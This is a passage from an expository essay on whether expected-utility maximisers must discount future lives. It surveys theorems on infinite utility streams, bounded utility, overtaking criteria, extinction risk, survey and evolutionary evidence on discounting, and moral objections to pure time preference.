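Nora adds up lives and gives each the same weight, which works only when the total is finite. Suppose humanity lasts for ever, and other people will save one life every year whatever the rescue fund does. Then infinitely many people are rescued whether the fund saves three people today or four in fifty years. Adding 3 or 4 to infinity makes no difference, so Nora can no longer use her rule to choose between the two options. Dan, who discounts at 1% a year, can still choose. The yearly rescues add about 100 to each of his totals, so he prefers saving three people today, with a total of about 103, to saving four in fifty years, with about 102.43.

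This is the strongest argument that a maximiser must discount, and Perplexed put it to Tyler in terms of ideal and practical utility functions. A practical function is a usable approximation to an ideal one, so if the ideal function gives infinite totals, a faithful approximation will too. Perplexed concluded that the ideal function itself must discount.

Infinite utilities also cause problems for choices between gambles. Any chance of an infinite outcome, however small, has infinite expected utility, so the agent would value a one-in-a-million chance of endless rescues as highly as the certainty of them. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no gamble between an endless future and immediate extinction could be exactly as good as a long but finite future.

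Sometimes no option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example it attributes to David Gale. Infinitely many generations must share a cake that never spoils, and the more cake a generation has, the less good another slice does it. Moving cake from a generation with more to one with less is always an improvement, so only an equal division could be best. But an equal division among infinitely many generations gives everybody nothing, which is the worst division.

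### Koopmans and Diamond

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from five postulates about endless programmes of consumption. The postulates are continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, a form of separability, and the existence of a best and a worst programme. Continuity requires that very similar programmes have nearly equal utility. Sensitivity requires that a change in first-period consumption can change utility.

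The postulates' combined effect is easiest to see when utility is a sum over years. Stationarity makes each year's weight a fixed multiple, β, of the previous year's weight, and for finite histories β need not be below 1. But suppose an agent with β = 1 must choose between saving one life today and saving an average of ε lives in every later year, for ever. If ε is positive, however small, the yearly gains eventually add up to more than one life, so the agent prefers them, whereas if ε is zero it prefers to save the life today. An arbitrarily small change to each year therefore reverses its preference, which continuity forbids. The same happens if β is above 1. At β = 0.99 the yearly gains are worth 99ε in total, so the agent still saves the life today when ε is below about 0.01, as continuity requires.

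*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) quotes Koopmans's explanation that he wanted to define a consumer's impatience precisely, and chose an endless horizon to avoid the complications of ageing and a limited lifespan. He did not set out to show how society should treat later generations, but Kenneth Arrow called the result a "crushing answer" to those who would give all generations equal weight. Arrow imagined that only the first generation can invest, and that each unit it gives up yields a fixed return every year for ever. Without discounting, however much of its income that generation invests, short of all of it, it should invest more, just as the go player should take lessons for ever.

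Koopmans kept "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. Peter Diamond, who extended his work, later told Nicholas Stern that such results should not be used to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) examines what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. An infinite utility stream is an endless list of numbers, each representing one generation's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a function on such streams cannot weight all generations equally if it is continuous and rises whenever some generation gains and none loses.

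How much this proves depends on what continuity means, and Diamond used two measures of how close streams are. By one measure, streams are close if they nearly agree for a long enough initial stretch. A date-indifferent agent thinks a history with a single rescue, in year t, is equally good for every t. But as t grows, this history gets closer to one with no rescue, since the two agree until year t. By continuity, a rescue today is therefore no better than no rescue. Assuming this version of continuity nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion, because it treats any difference that comes late enough as small. The horizon continuity that Pitis uses to derive discounting has the same effect.

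Diamond's other measure is the largest difference in any single generation. By this measure, a rescue makes the same difference however late it happens, so continuity is not biased towards the present in that way, but it still conflicts with equal treatment.

Koopmans's theorem is about programmes that are certain. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to choices under risk and obtained stronger results about impatience. *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) identifies a stationarity condition as the key to deriving discounted expected utility in a framework like Savage's.

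### The theorem of Basu and Mitra

Someone who wants to keep equal treatment could try giving up continuity between streams. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that this is not enough. Let W be a function that gives every infinite utility stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. They considered two conditions:

- Pareto: if at least one generation is better off in stream x than in stream y, and none is worse off, then W(x) > W(y).
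- Anonymity: if two generations swap their levels of well-being, W does not change.

No function satisfies both, even if each generation's well-being has only two possible levels.

The proof compares two kinds of infinity. Suppose rescuers save either one person or nobody each year. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on) and pair each with its own year. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let H(r) be the history in which rescuers save someone in exactly those years whose rational number is below r. Let H⁺(r) be the same history with one extra rescue, in a year that had none. By the Pareto condition, W(H⁺(r)) is higher than W(H(r)), so the two values have a gap between them on the number line.

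The gaps for different values of r cannot overlap. Take r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, and suppose that the extra rescue in H⁺(0.3) happens in the year paired with 0.7. By anonymity, we can swap that year's outcome with that of the year paired with 0.35 and leave W unchanged. Every rescue in the resulting history also happens in H(0.4), which has others as well, such as the one in the year paired with 0.36. By the Pareto condition, W(H(0.4)) is therefore higher than W(H⁺(0.3)), and the gap for 0.4 starts above the end of the gap for 0.3. The same argument works for any two values of r. (If the extra rescue already falls in a year below the larger value, no swap is necessary.)

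So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap. Each gap contains a rational number, and no two gaps share one. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so there are too few rational numbers for all the gaps. The function W therefore cannot exist.

This is a serious result for expected utility theory because, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent who satisfies the four axioms has a real-valued utility function. If such an agent ranks all infinite streams, it must give up the Pareto condition or anonymity. Dan gives up anonymity. Nora wanted to keep both, so to rank all endless histories she must violate at least one of the four axioms.

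### Which gains can a date-indifferent function ignore?

An agent could keep anonymity (indifference to dates) and a real-valued utility by weakening the Pareto condition to ignore some gains. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that ignoring gains to finitely many generations is not enough, because no anonymous real-valued function rises whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Such functions do exist if they need only rise when every generation gains.

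Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require slightly more. Their function must rise if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They prove that this is compatible with anonymity exactly when the possible levels of well-being contain no sequence ordered like the integers, endless both upwards and downwards. The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition because no sequence of them can descend forever. The numbers between 0 and 1 do not, because they include the sequence …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

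When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, a stream ranks higher if fewer of its generations are at the lowest level. If two streams tie, the ranking depends on the next level, and so on. The counting stops at the first level that infinitely many generations share. The resulting function is stationary and date-indifferent, so stationarity does not force an agent to discount if the agent may ignore enough gains.

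This function has a serious drawback in the test question. Suppose that a year's level is the number of lives saved in it, and that other people will save one person every year anyway. Infinitely many years are then at level 1 whatever the fund does, and the function assigns the same value to saving three people today, saving four in fifty years and saving nobody. In other futures it can assign a higher value to finite gains, for example when they help the only generation at the lowest level.

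One can also limit which streams the function has to rank. Basu and Mitra show in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably* that real-valued functions become possible in various ways if one weakens the Pareto condition or restricts the streams. Suppose the fund considers only histories that differ in finitely many years from what would happen without it. It can then count the lives each option adds to this background, which gives 3 and 4. On this limited set, the count satisfies both the Pareto condition and anonymity. The impossibility proof does not apply because it needs histories like H(0.3) and H(0.4), which differ in infinitely many years.

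The test question is of this limited kind if each rescue affects nothing else. Real rescues may not be limited in this way, because the people saved may have descendants for as long as humanity lasts.

### Equal weight for a million years

Giving up anonymity does not have to affect the next fifty years. As under Pitis's axioms, an agent can put off all its discounting, for example by giving full weight to every life in the next million years and discounting at 1% a year only after that:

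D(t) = 1 for t up to 1,000,000, and D(t) = e^(−0.01(t − 1,000,000)) afterwards

If there is a limit to how many lives anyone can save in a year, every total is finite. The agent satisfies the Pareto condition, violates anonymity only when a swap involves a year more than a million years away, and saves the four. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore does not settle the test question.

Stationarity rules out these weights because it requires them to fall by the same proportion over the next fifty years as over any fifty years after the first million. A problem about the endless future therefore affects choices about the near future. But an agent that started discounting on a fixed calendar date a million years away would be time consistent without being stationary.

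Even a stationary agent may discount very slowly. Any rate above zero makes the totals finite if the yearly amounts are bounded. At 0.0001% a year, the four later lives count as 3.9998, so the agent saves them rather than the three. An argument from infinity would justify saving the three only if it established a rate above 0.575%, and the theorems of Koopmans, Diamond, and Basu and Mitra do not establish one.

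Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that discounting keeps the total finite only when the discounted population is finite. If the number of lives saved each year grows by 2% and the agent discounts at 1%, each year adds about 1% more to the total than the year before. To keep the total finite, the agent would have to raise its discount rate above 2%, even though the value of later lives had not changed.

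They also object that a discounted sum is a "dictatorship of the present". If an agent who maximises this sum prefers one future to another, there is some date after which nothing that happens to later generations could reverse the preference. Graciela Chichilnisky's alternative adds a second term to the discounted sum, based on the level of well-being in the very long run, so that later generations as a whole keep some influence. The second term makes no difference to the test question, because neither rescue changes the long-run level.

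### Bounded utility

An agent can also keep its utilities finite by making each further life add less. Let N be the number of lives saved in a whole history, and let

u = 1 − e^(−N)

This utility never exceeds 1 and depends on how many lives people save, but not when they save them. Saving three lives gives a utility of 0.950 and saving four gives 0.982, so if nobody else saves any lives, the agent saves the four.

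If N is infinite, u is 1. When other people save one life a year for ever, saving three and saving four both have a utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them, which violates the Pareto condition. But if it has any doubt that the yearly rescues will go on for ever, however small, it prefers to save four. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that they go on for ever, and a 1% chance that the fund's rescues are the only ones. The expected utility of saving three is then 0.9995, and that of saving four is 0.9998.

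This function makes the agent averse to risk. The agent would rather save three people for certain than take a 95% chance of saving a billion. Replacing N with N divided by ten billion removes that result, because the agent then values a billion lives nearly a billion times as much as one. But value still diminishes at larger numbers, whatever the scale. *Chasing Infinities* rejects built-in discounting but accepts diminishing returns, out of a related worry that the huge number of possible future lives could otherwise justify absurd gambles.

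Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded. This is because Savage's agent must have preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. If utility had no upper limit, one act would yield at least 2 units of utility if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, at least 4 if on the second, at least 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds at least 1 to the act's expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the sum is infinite, and the problem with infinite utilities returns even though every outcome has finite utility.

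If Nora thinks any number of lives is possible, she therefore violates Savage's axioms even without an endless future. She satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if her lotteries have only finitely many outcomes. Savage's axioms limit the utility of whole histories, but they don't require her to give later lives less weight. For example, the function 1 − e^(−N), where N is the number of lives, is bounded and gives a life in 2076 exactly the same weight as a life today.

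### Ranking histories without totals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, thought that infinite totals should be handled with better mathematics. In a 2008 essay against built-in discounting, he criticised designers who could not make their calculations work for an infinite horizon and so proposed an AI that stops planning after a thousand years. He wrote that such an AI would accept an action that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001. When a reader favoured bounded utility, Yudkowsky replied that people whose own utility is unbounded should work out how to handle unbounded functions rather than give an AI a bounded one.

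One reader replied to Yudkowsky that the AI would do better than he feared, because the people alive in year 1,000 would not want to live in a galaxy about to explode. Another asked why he assumed that human utility functions are unbounded. Yudkowsky was right that the difficulty of comparing infinite totals is no evidence that later people matter less. But no real-valued function satisfies both of Basu and Mitra's conditions on all infinite streams, so a better mathematical method would have to rank histories in some other way.

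In 1928, Frank Ramsey found a way to rank endless futures without discounting. He assumed that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and proposed minimising the total shortfall from it. If the shortfall is 100 this year and halves every year afterwards, the total shortfall is 200, even though total well-being is infinite. Koopmans's contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* presents this as a way to keep neutrality between present and future by ranking only an eligible set of paths, when the others are clearly worse. The method fails if no available path approaches Bliss quickly enough to keep the total shortfall finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues expect suitable paths to be rare, especially given the climate change that earlier choices have already made unavoidable.

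The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, covers more cases. It compares the running totals of two histories year by year, and one history is better if its total is always ahead after some date. In the test question, saving three puts the early option ahead by three lives for the first fifty years. From 2076 onwards, the later option is always ahead by one life, so it is better. The lives that other people save make no difference because they add the same number to both totals.

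Tyler's proposal to maximise utility over T years and let T grow without limit is an informal version of this criterion. Perplexed's premise that endless totals are infinite does not refute it, because the fund compares only finite totals, and the difference between them settles at one life.

Overtaking leaves some pairs of histories unranked. Suppose one history has one rescue in year 1 and two in every odd year after that, while another has two in every even year. The running totals are 1 and 0 after year 1, 1 and 2 after year 2, 3 and 2 after year 3, and 3 and 4 after year 4. The lead changes every year, so neither history overtakes the other. An agent who uses only this criterion therefore violates completeness. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) also prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function can preserve the overtaking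 criterion's rankings.

In 2018 Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld proposed a way to compare more histories. They calculate the discounted difference between two histories, then let the discount rate fall towards zero. At rates of about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% a year, the discounted value of the four later lives minus that of the three earlier ones is −0.58, 0.80 and 0.98. The difference approaches 1, so the later rescue is better. The difference between the two histories whose lead keeps changing approaches zero, so they are equally good. The method uses discounting to reach a ranking, but the final ranking does not discount the future.

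This criterion is also incomplete, which Chichilnisky and colleagues regard as a serious fault. They argue that incompleteness can make an agent's choices unpredictable even when there is no uncertainty. None of these criteria deals satisfactorily with Gale's cake either, but the problem there is that every division can be improved, and a better ranking cannot change that.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy the Pareto condition and anonymity. No real-valued utility function represents such a ranking, so extending one to lotteries must violate continuity or independence. Dubey and Laguzzi show that if the levels of well-being include a copy of the integers, no such ranking can be constructed explicitly. In that case, Svensson's proof gives the fund no procedure for comparing two arbitrary histories.

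### When survival risk makes totals finite

Humanity may not last for ever, and the chance that it ends can make the expected total finite without any built-in discounting. Suppose that people save one life a year until extinction. With a constant hazard rate h, the expected total is

∫₀^∞ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h

At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, this comes to 1,000 lives. Nora can add either the fund's three lives or the 3.80 she expects from waiting, so she waits.

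A hazard rate that falls quickly enough does not have this effect. If it is 1/(1 + t) per year, the chance of surviving to year t is also 1/(1 + t). That approaches zero, so extinction is certain to come eventually. But the expected number of lives saved by year T is

∫₀^T 1/(1 + t) dt = ln(1 + T)

which grows without limit. It grows very slowly, reaching only 13.8 after a million years, yet the expected total is infinite. The condition for a finite total is that the survival probabilities, each multiplied by the number of lives at stake in that year, have a finite sum. Certainty that humanity will end is not enough.

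Chichilnisky and colleagues state that expected total utility is finite whenever the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's utility lies between fixed limits. To see why, let B be the largest possible size of one person's utility, positive or negative. Each possible person adds or subtracts at most B times the chance that they will exist, so the size of expected total utility is at most B times the expected number of people. An agent can then maximise expected total utility while treating everyone who exists equally, whatever their date of birth.

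They consider the condition plausible if the world's population stabilises and there is always some chance of extinction, however small. But the chance must not shrink too fast. A hazard of 1/(1 + t) is positive every year but still gives an infinite expected number of people if the population is stable. If the population grows by 1% a year for ever, a constant hazard must be above 1% a year to keep the expected number finite.

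The expected total can become infinite again if the hazard is uncertain. Under Sozou's assumption about unknown hazards, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which sums to infinity over all future years for every value of k. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the hazard is zero makes the expected total infinite, if people would then go on saving lives for ever.

Tyler dismissed the endless future by pointing to the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains. He thought it more useful to ask whether to discount over one year, a thousand or ten thousand. Heat death would keep Nora's total finite only if she were certain it would happen. If she gives an endless future any chance, she can instead apply the overtaking criterion to the expected running totals. The background rescues cancel out, and her choice again depends only on whether humanity's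 chance of surviving until 2076 is above 75%.

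## Is the discounting that people show built in or derived?

Tyler thought that danger, ageing and limited foresight explain most of the discounting found in living things. If that is true of people, many who would save the three today care just as much about later lives but doubt that the later rescue will happen or make a difference. Perplexed thought that some discounting is more basic. Evidence on this comes from surveys, experiments and evolutionary theory.

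### Changing the risk

The LessWrong participant's test was to make an agent's life safer and see whether it discounted less. Another participant replied that discounting less would show only that the agent is rational, because any sensible agent should care more about later rewards when it is more likely to live to receive them, whether or not it also has a built-in preference for earlier ones.

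Suppose three people each face a 2% annual risk of death, and a vaccine halves it. Ana has no built-in discounting, Ben has a built-in rate of 1%, and Cleo discounts at 2% whatever her risk of death.

| Person | Discount rate before the vaccine | Discount rate after the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1% |
| Ben | 3% | 2% |
| Cleo | 2% | 2% |

The test identifies Cleo, whose choices before the vaccine were the same as Ana's. It can't distinguish Ana from Ben, because both their rates fall by one percentage point. To find Ben's built-in discounting, we have to subtract the risk of death from his total rate. This requires knowing how large he thinks the risk is. It also assumes that, unlike Bommier's agent, he isn't averse to risk about his whole life.

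Researchers can rarely change how long people expect to live, but they can ask about other people's lives, where the respondent's own survival should matter less.

### How many later lives equal one life today?

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. One would save the 100 people now, and the other would save the 200 later. The interviewer then repeated the question after making the rejected programme more attractive or the chosen one less attractive. The numbers of lives and the delay varied between households.

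From these answers, the economists estimated how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today:

| Delay in years | Later lives equal to one today | Implied annual discount rate | Later lives if the weight is 1/(1 + 0.2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 3 |
| 25 | 6 | 7.2% | 6 |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% | 11 |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% | 21 |

The implied rate is ln(6)/25, or about 7.2%, for 25 years and ln(45)/100, or about 3.8%, for 100 years. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than six times the break-even rate of 0.575%. At the fifty-year rate, the four later lives in the test question count as 4/11, or 0.36, of one life today, so the median respondent would save the three lives today and would switch only if about 33 later lives could be saved instead.

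Opinions varied widely. About one respondent in ten preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people, while 47% would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 a century from now.

The implied rates fall as the delay grows, so a constant built-in rate does not fit the medians. The last column uses the hyperbolic weights that Sozou derived from an unknown hazard, with a mean hazard of 20% a year. These fit the medians well up to fifty years, although a different group of people answered for each delay. But hardly anyone believes that humanity faces a 20% annual risk of extinction. If the respondents' discounting was derived, most of it must have come from doubts about something other than extinction.

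### The reasons respondents gave

Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose the present programme to explain why. In the survey that covered delays of 25 and 50 years, in and around Washington, D.C., these were the main answers:

| Reason for always saving people today | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| One should live day by day | 31.7% |
| Technological progress will provide ways to save people later | 31.3% |
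| The future is uncertain | 15.4% |
| The life saved may be the respondent's own or a relative's | 6.5% |
| Saving lives now means more lives in the future | 2.8% |

Nearly half of the answers concerned technology, uncertainty or the later effects of a rescue. These are reasons for derived discounting, because they would disappear if the respondent were sure that the later people needed help, the programme would work and the two rescues had similar consequences. Living day by day comes closest to a built-in preference for the present, but it might also be a rule of thumb for an unpredictable world. Caring more about one's family is instead a preference about who survives, and it favours the present only because one's family is alive now.

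Belief in future technology can have a large effect on people's answers. Suppose someone values lives equally at all dates but thinks there is a 91% chance that a new treatment will save the later people anyway. A programme that saves eleven people fifty years from now then adds only about one life on average, so this person would give the median answer. In the test question, a chance of just over 25% would be enough for them to choose the three.

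*Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), an earlier paper on the Maryland and Washington surveys, tested the effect of leaving out people with this belief. Among Maryland respondents who always chose the present programme, 47% had picked the explanation that society would save the later people some other way. Without them, the average discount rate fell from about 8% to 6.5% for a delay of 25 years, and from about 3% to 2.7% for a century. So this belief doesn't account for most of the discounting in the surveys. But the remaining rates still reflect respondents' other doubts, so they can't be read as purely built in.

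Some people may not have had a discount rate at all. In the Washington survey, about 44% chose to save people today whether the other programme would save 1,000 people in fifty years or 15,000. A high enough discount rate could explain their answers, but they may have been unwilling to give up lives today for any number of lives later, like the agent that assigns utility only to helping people who are in danger now.

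Better surveys would ask respondents how likely they think the later rescue is to succeed. If someone treats eleven lives in fifty years as equal to one today, but gives the later rescue only a 60% chance of success, they are comparing one life with an expected 6.6. Their remaining discount rate is ln(6.6)/50, or about 3.8% a year, instead of 4.8%.

### Varying certainty and distance separately

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) came closer to this by varying the chance of success and the date independently. Their six studies had 5,095 American participants in total. In the first, 246 people chose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people in a future generation. The chance of saving the ten ranged from 0% to 100%, and the ten lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now.

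Someone like Nora, who counts lives equally, would choose the ten lives whenever the chance was above 10%, however far in the future they were. Dan, who discounts at 1% a year, would need a chance of about 27% if they were a century away. He would never choose the ten at 1,000 years, because even ten certain lives would then count for less than a thousandth of one life today.

Participants were more willing to save the ten when success was more certain, as both Nora and Dan would be. But they also required more certainty when the beneficiaries lived further in the future. Since the stated chance of success was the same for each time period, this looks like built-in discounting. Participants may instead have doubted the stated chances. A promise that an action today will certainly save ten people in 100,000 years is hard to believe, and harder than the same promise about the next century.

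People who already care less about later generations might also use uncertainty as an excuse. Law and colleagues tested this in their later studies and concluded that the influence runs mainly from beliefs about certainty to concern for future people. That supports taking the reasons people gave in the earlier surveys seriously, at least as part of the explanation.

People may discount the future partly because of how they feel about it, and not only because they think future outcomes are less certain. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* presents evidence that people feel less empathy for future suffering than for equivalent suffering now. Someone who feels this way might prefer to help a person now rather than later, even if they were convinced that the help would work in both cases. They might also see the weaker feeling as a failure of imagination and try to correct for it.

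### Different questions, different rates

If people had a fixed, built-in discount rate for lives, the same rate should appear however researchers worded the question. Shane Frederick's 2003 survey, which Lloyd discusses, gave 401 respondents several versions of the question. The results varied widely, and many versions revealed no preference for the present generation. People discounted less when they named the number of later lives that would make two programmes equally good than when they chose between programmes with the numbers given. Frederick suggested that some wordings bring uncertainty and similar considerations to mind while others suppress them.

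People may also choose differently when asked about a whole sequence of events. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec offered people dinner at a good French restaurant in one month or in two, and most chose the earlier date. They then asked another group to choose between two sequences, each with one French dinner and one dinner at home. Most of this group put the French dinner in the second month. Most people would have eaten at home in the other month anyway, so the two groups faced nearly the same choice. Mentioning the dinner at home seems to have made people think about saving the best until last.

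Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 American students to rate three ways of saving 24 people over three years: all in the first year, all in the last, or eight each year. Other versions involved 600 people, began 15 years later, or described deaths instead of rescues.

Nora would give all three sequences the same rating. Dan would rate saving everyone in the first year highest and saving everyone in the last year lowest. But in each of the eight versions, 55% to 62% of the students rated the even sequence highest. Only two students answered as positive discounters throughout, three consistently answered as if later lives counted for more, and none gave equal ratings throughout.

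Most of these students seem to have cared about how rescues were distributed over time, a preference that no discount rate can represent. But three years is a short period, and people who prefer to spread rescues evenly over it could still discount over fifty years. Still, in a survey that offered only two dates, this preference could look like discounting if respondents expected plenty of other rescues at the later date.

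### Does the respondent's own lifespan matter?

*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future utility from discounting other people's. A respondent's life expectancy gives them a reason to discount their own future utility but not, by itself, that of strangers. If life expectancy affects their answers about strangers, they may be thinking about whether they or their families will benefit.

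The surveys by Cropper and colleagues show some sign of this. For delays of at least 25 years, each extra decade of age raised the discount rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Parents with children at home had rates about 1.5 points higher, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while they were young. But 40% of respondents in the national survey said they had considered how the programmes would affect themselves or their families, and they were not significantly more likely to choose the present.

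Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested the idea more directly by asking 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of policies whose cost, purpose, number of lives saved and delay varied at random. If people discount later rescues because they won't live to see them, support should fall sharply once the delay extends past their own death, and any further delay should make little difference.

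In Barnfield's study, support for a policy kept falling as its benefits moved further into the future. Compared with a policy that would pay off during their lifetime, respondents were 8 percentage points less likely to choose one that would pay off shortly after their death, and 14 points less likely to choose one that would pay off long after it. Among respondents aged 55 and over, a delay of 50 years instead of 10 lowered support by 19 points, and a delay of 100 years lowered it by a further 13, although few of them could expect to live even 50 more years. Barnfield concludes that selfishness doesn't drive the preference for earlier benefits. His respondents also cared more about how many lives a policy would save than about when it would save them, and preferred larger later benefits to smaller earlier ones.

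People's beliefs about their own survival don't seem to explain impatience over their own money either. *Excessive discounting, longevity expectations, and retirement saving* found in an online survey that excessive discounting was common but not linked to how long people expected to live. Awareness of death could even make people care more about the future. *It's Only a Matter of Time* describes experiments on whether thinking about death makes people more generous to later generations by making them want to leave something that lasts.

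The proposed test varies the agent's own risk of dying, which probably explains little of people's discounting of strangers' lives. The rest could still be derived. For example, someone who never thinks about their own death may still doubt that a government programme will save anyone in 2076.

### How evolution could build discounting in

Cleo's fixed rate might once have been useful. If her ancestors usually faced a 2% annual risk of death, natural selection could have given them an urge to take earlier rewards even if they didn't understand the risk. Tyler accepted that some animals probably discount in this way, although he thought his own discounting was entirely instrumental.

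Such an urge can evolve even though selection doesn't favour early descendants for their own sake. Traits spread if they leave more descendants in the long run. An animal that postpones breeding may die first, and in a growing population its offspring will also have less time to multiply. If the hazard rate of death is h and the population grows at rate n, a child born t years from now contributes

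e^(−(h + n)t)

times as much to the animal's long-run share of the population as a child born today. With h at 2% and n at 1%, a child born in twenty years has about 55% of the weight of one born now.

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson showed in 2009 that selection favours discounting at this combined rate, h + n, when individuals' risks are independent, and at a higher rate when disasters strike the whole population together.

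To see why, imagine a population that neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. If an average of 2% of its members die each year, independently of one another, the rate is about 2%. Now suppose that the average annual chance of survival is still 98%, but that one year in a hundred, at random, brings a catastrophe that kills 90% of the population. Survival is about 98.9% in other years. Over many years, the population's size depends on the product of the yearly survival rates, so we have to average their logarithms:

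−(0.99 · ln 0.989 + 0.01 · ln 0.1) ≈ 0.034

Births must therefore add about 3.4% a year to make up for the deaths. A parent who delays having children gives up that growth, so selection favours a discount rate of about 3.4% instead of 2%.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers reached a similar figure in 1994 by considering gifts between generations. A mother can use a resource herself or arrange for her daughter to have it a generation later, at the same age. The daughter carries on average half of her mother's genes, so the same benefit to her is half as effective at spreading the mother's genes. Rogers concluded that people should discount by half per generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is ln(2)/30, or about 2.3% a year; his own estimate was about 2%.

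One weakness of this argument is that a gift to the daughter today would also benefit someone with half the mother's genes. The factor of one half comes from changing the person, and it appears as a yearly rate only because Rogers's comparison changes the date at the same time. Rogers also predicted that young adults would discount more than their elders, whereas in the surveys about saving lives the older respondents discounted more. Those surveys are not a direct test of his theory, because they asked about strangers and his theory concerns people's own resources and those of their children.

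At 2% a year, the four later lives in the test question count as 1.47, so a person who applied either theory's rate to strangers would save the three. But it isn't clear why anyone should apply it to strangers. Both theories explain why an animal might favour earlier benefits to itself and its offspring, and a stranger's survival in fifty years has almost no effect on how many descendants the animal leaves. The predicted rates are also well below the median respondent's rates of 4.8% for a fifty-year delay and 16.8% for a five-year delay.

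These theories show that discounting can be built into a person even when risk explains how it arose. Someone who inherited a fixed urge to favour the present from ancestors who lived dangerously would still have that urge if the danger disappeared. But people who inherited a tendency to become more patient in safe surroundings would pass the proposed test for derived discounting, even if they never thought about probabilities.

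### People who may not be maximisers

This evidence about people's choices can show whether a utility function of either kind describes them, but it can't show that maximising expected utility requires discounting, because Nora and Dan both satisfy the axioms whatever other people prefer.

In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of one group chose 100 Dutch florins immediately over 110 florins in a month. Another group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins immediately and a 50% chance of 110 florins in a month, and only 39% chose the earlier option.

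By the independence axiom, halving the chance of receiving each payment should not change an agent's preference. Someone with a built-in discount rate that made the later 110 florins worth 95 now would compare 100 with 95 in the first case and 50 with 47.5 in the second, and would choose the earlier payment in both. Someone with no built-in discounting who thought a delayed payment always carried an extra risk would also make the same choice in both cases.

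A maximiser could switch to the later payment if it accepted the stated 50% chances but had doubted the promise that the later payment was certain. In that case its discounting was derived from this doubt, and stating the risk removed the discounting. The other explanation is that people are drawn to certainty for its own sake, and the immediate 100 florins lost this attraction once it became a gamble. People who choose this way violate the independence axiom, so a discount rate calculated from their choices does not measure how a rational maximiser weighs the future.

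## If discounting is not implied, should it be put into the utility function?

The axioms of expected utility do not determine how much weight to give later goods, so anyone who writes a utility function has to choose a discount rate, even if it is zero. The choice matters more morally when the goods belong to other people, because giving later strangers less weight may wrong them, while giving one's own later pleasures less weight is at worst foolish.

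### Discrimination by date

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky accepted discounting for inflation, for the return on other investments and for catastrophes that might destroy resources or the people who would use them. He objected only to a discount rate in our basic preferences. He thought that treating clean water for a poor family as 5% more important in 2008 than clean water for a similar family in 2009 was pure discrimination, no better than treating black and white people differently. He calculated that if each year has 95% of the weight of the year before, saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later, or of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people after 4,490 years.

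One reply is that rational agents may care about whatever they like. A commenter on LessWrong took this view, and Perplexed argued similarly that an agent may value later lives less for no further reason. The axioms of expected utility do allow such preferences. But they also allow a utility function that gives half weight to people of one race, and their allowing it does not make it morally acceptable. Yudkowsky's objection to discounting is moral, so anyone defending discounting needs to answer it on moral grounds.

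*Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) repeats an example from Cowen and Parfit (1992) in which you learn, just after turning twenty-one, that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death two thousand years away has about two billionths of the weight of a death today. Someone in Cleopatra's time who discounted at this rate would therefore have approved of the dessert if it was worth at least that fraction of a life.

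Even if we owe more to our contemporaries, that doesn't justify a constant discount rate, which also gives different weights to people who are all far from us in time. At 5%, Cowen calculates, one death 200 years from now is as bad as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. Impatience doesn't justify discounting either. A hungry person has a reason to want dinner soon, but people who don't exist yet are not waiting for anything, and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us.

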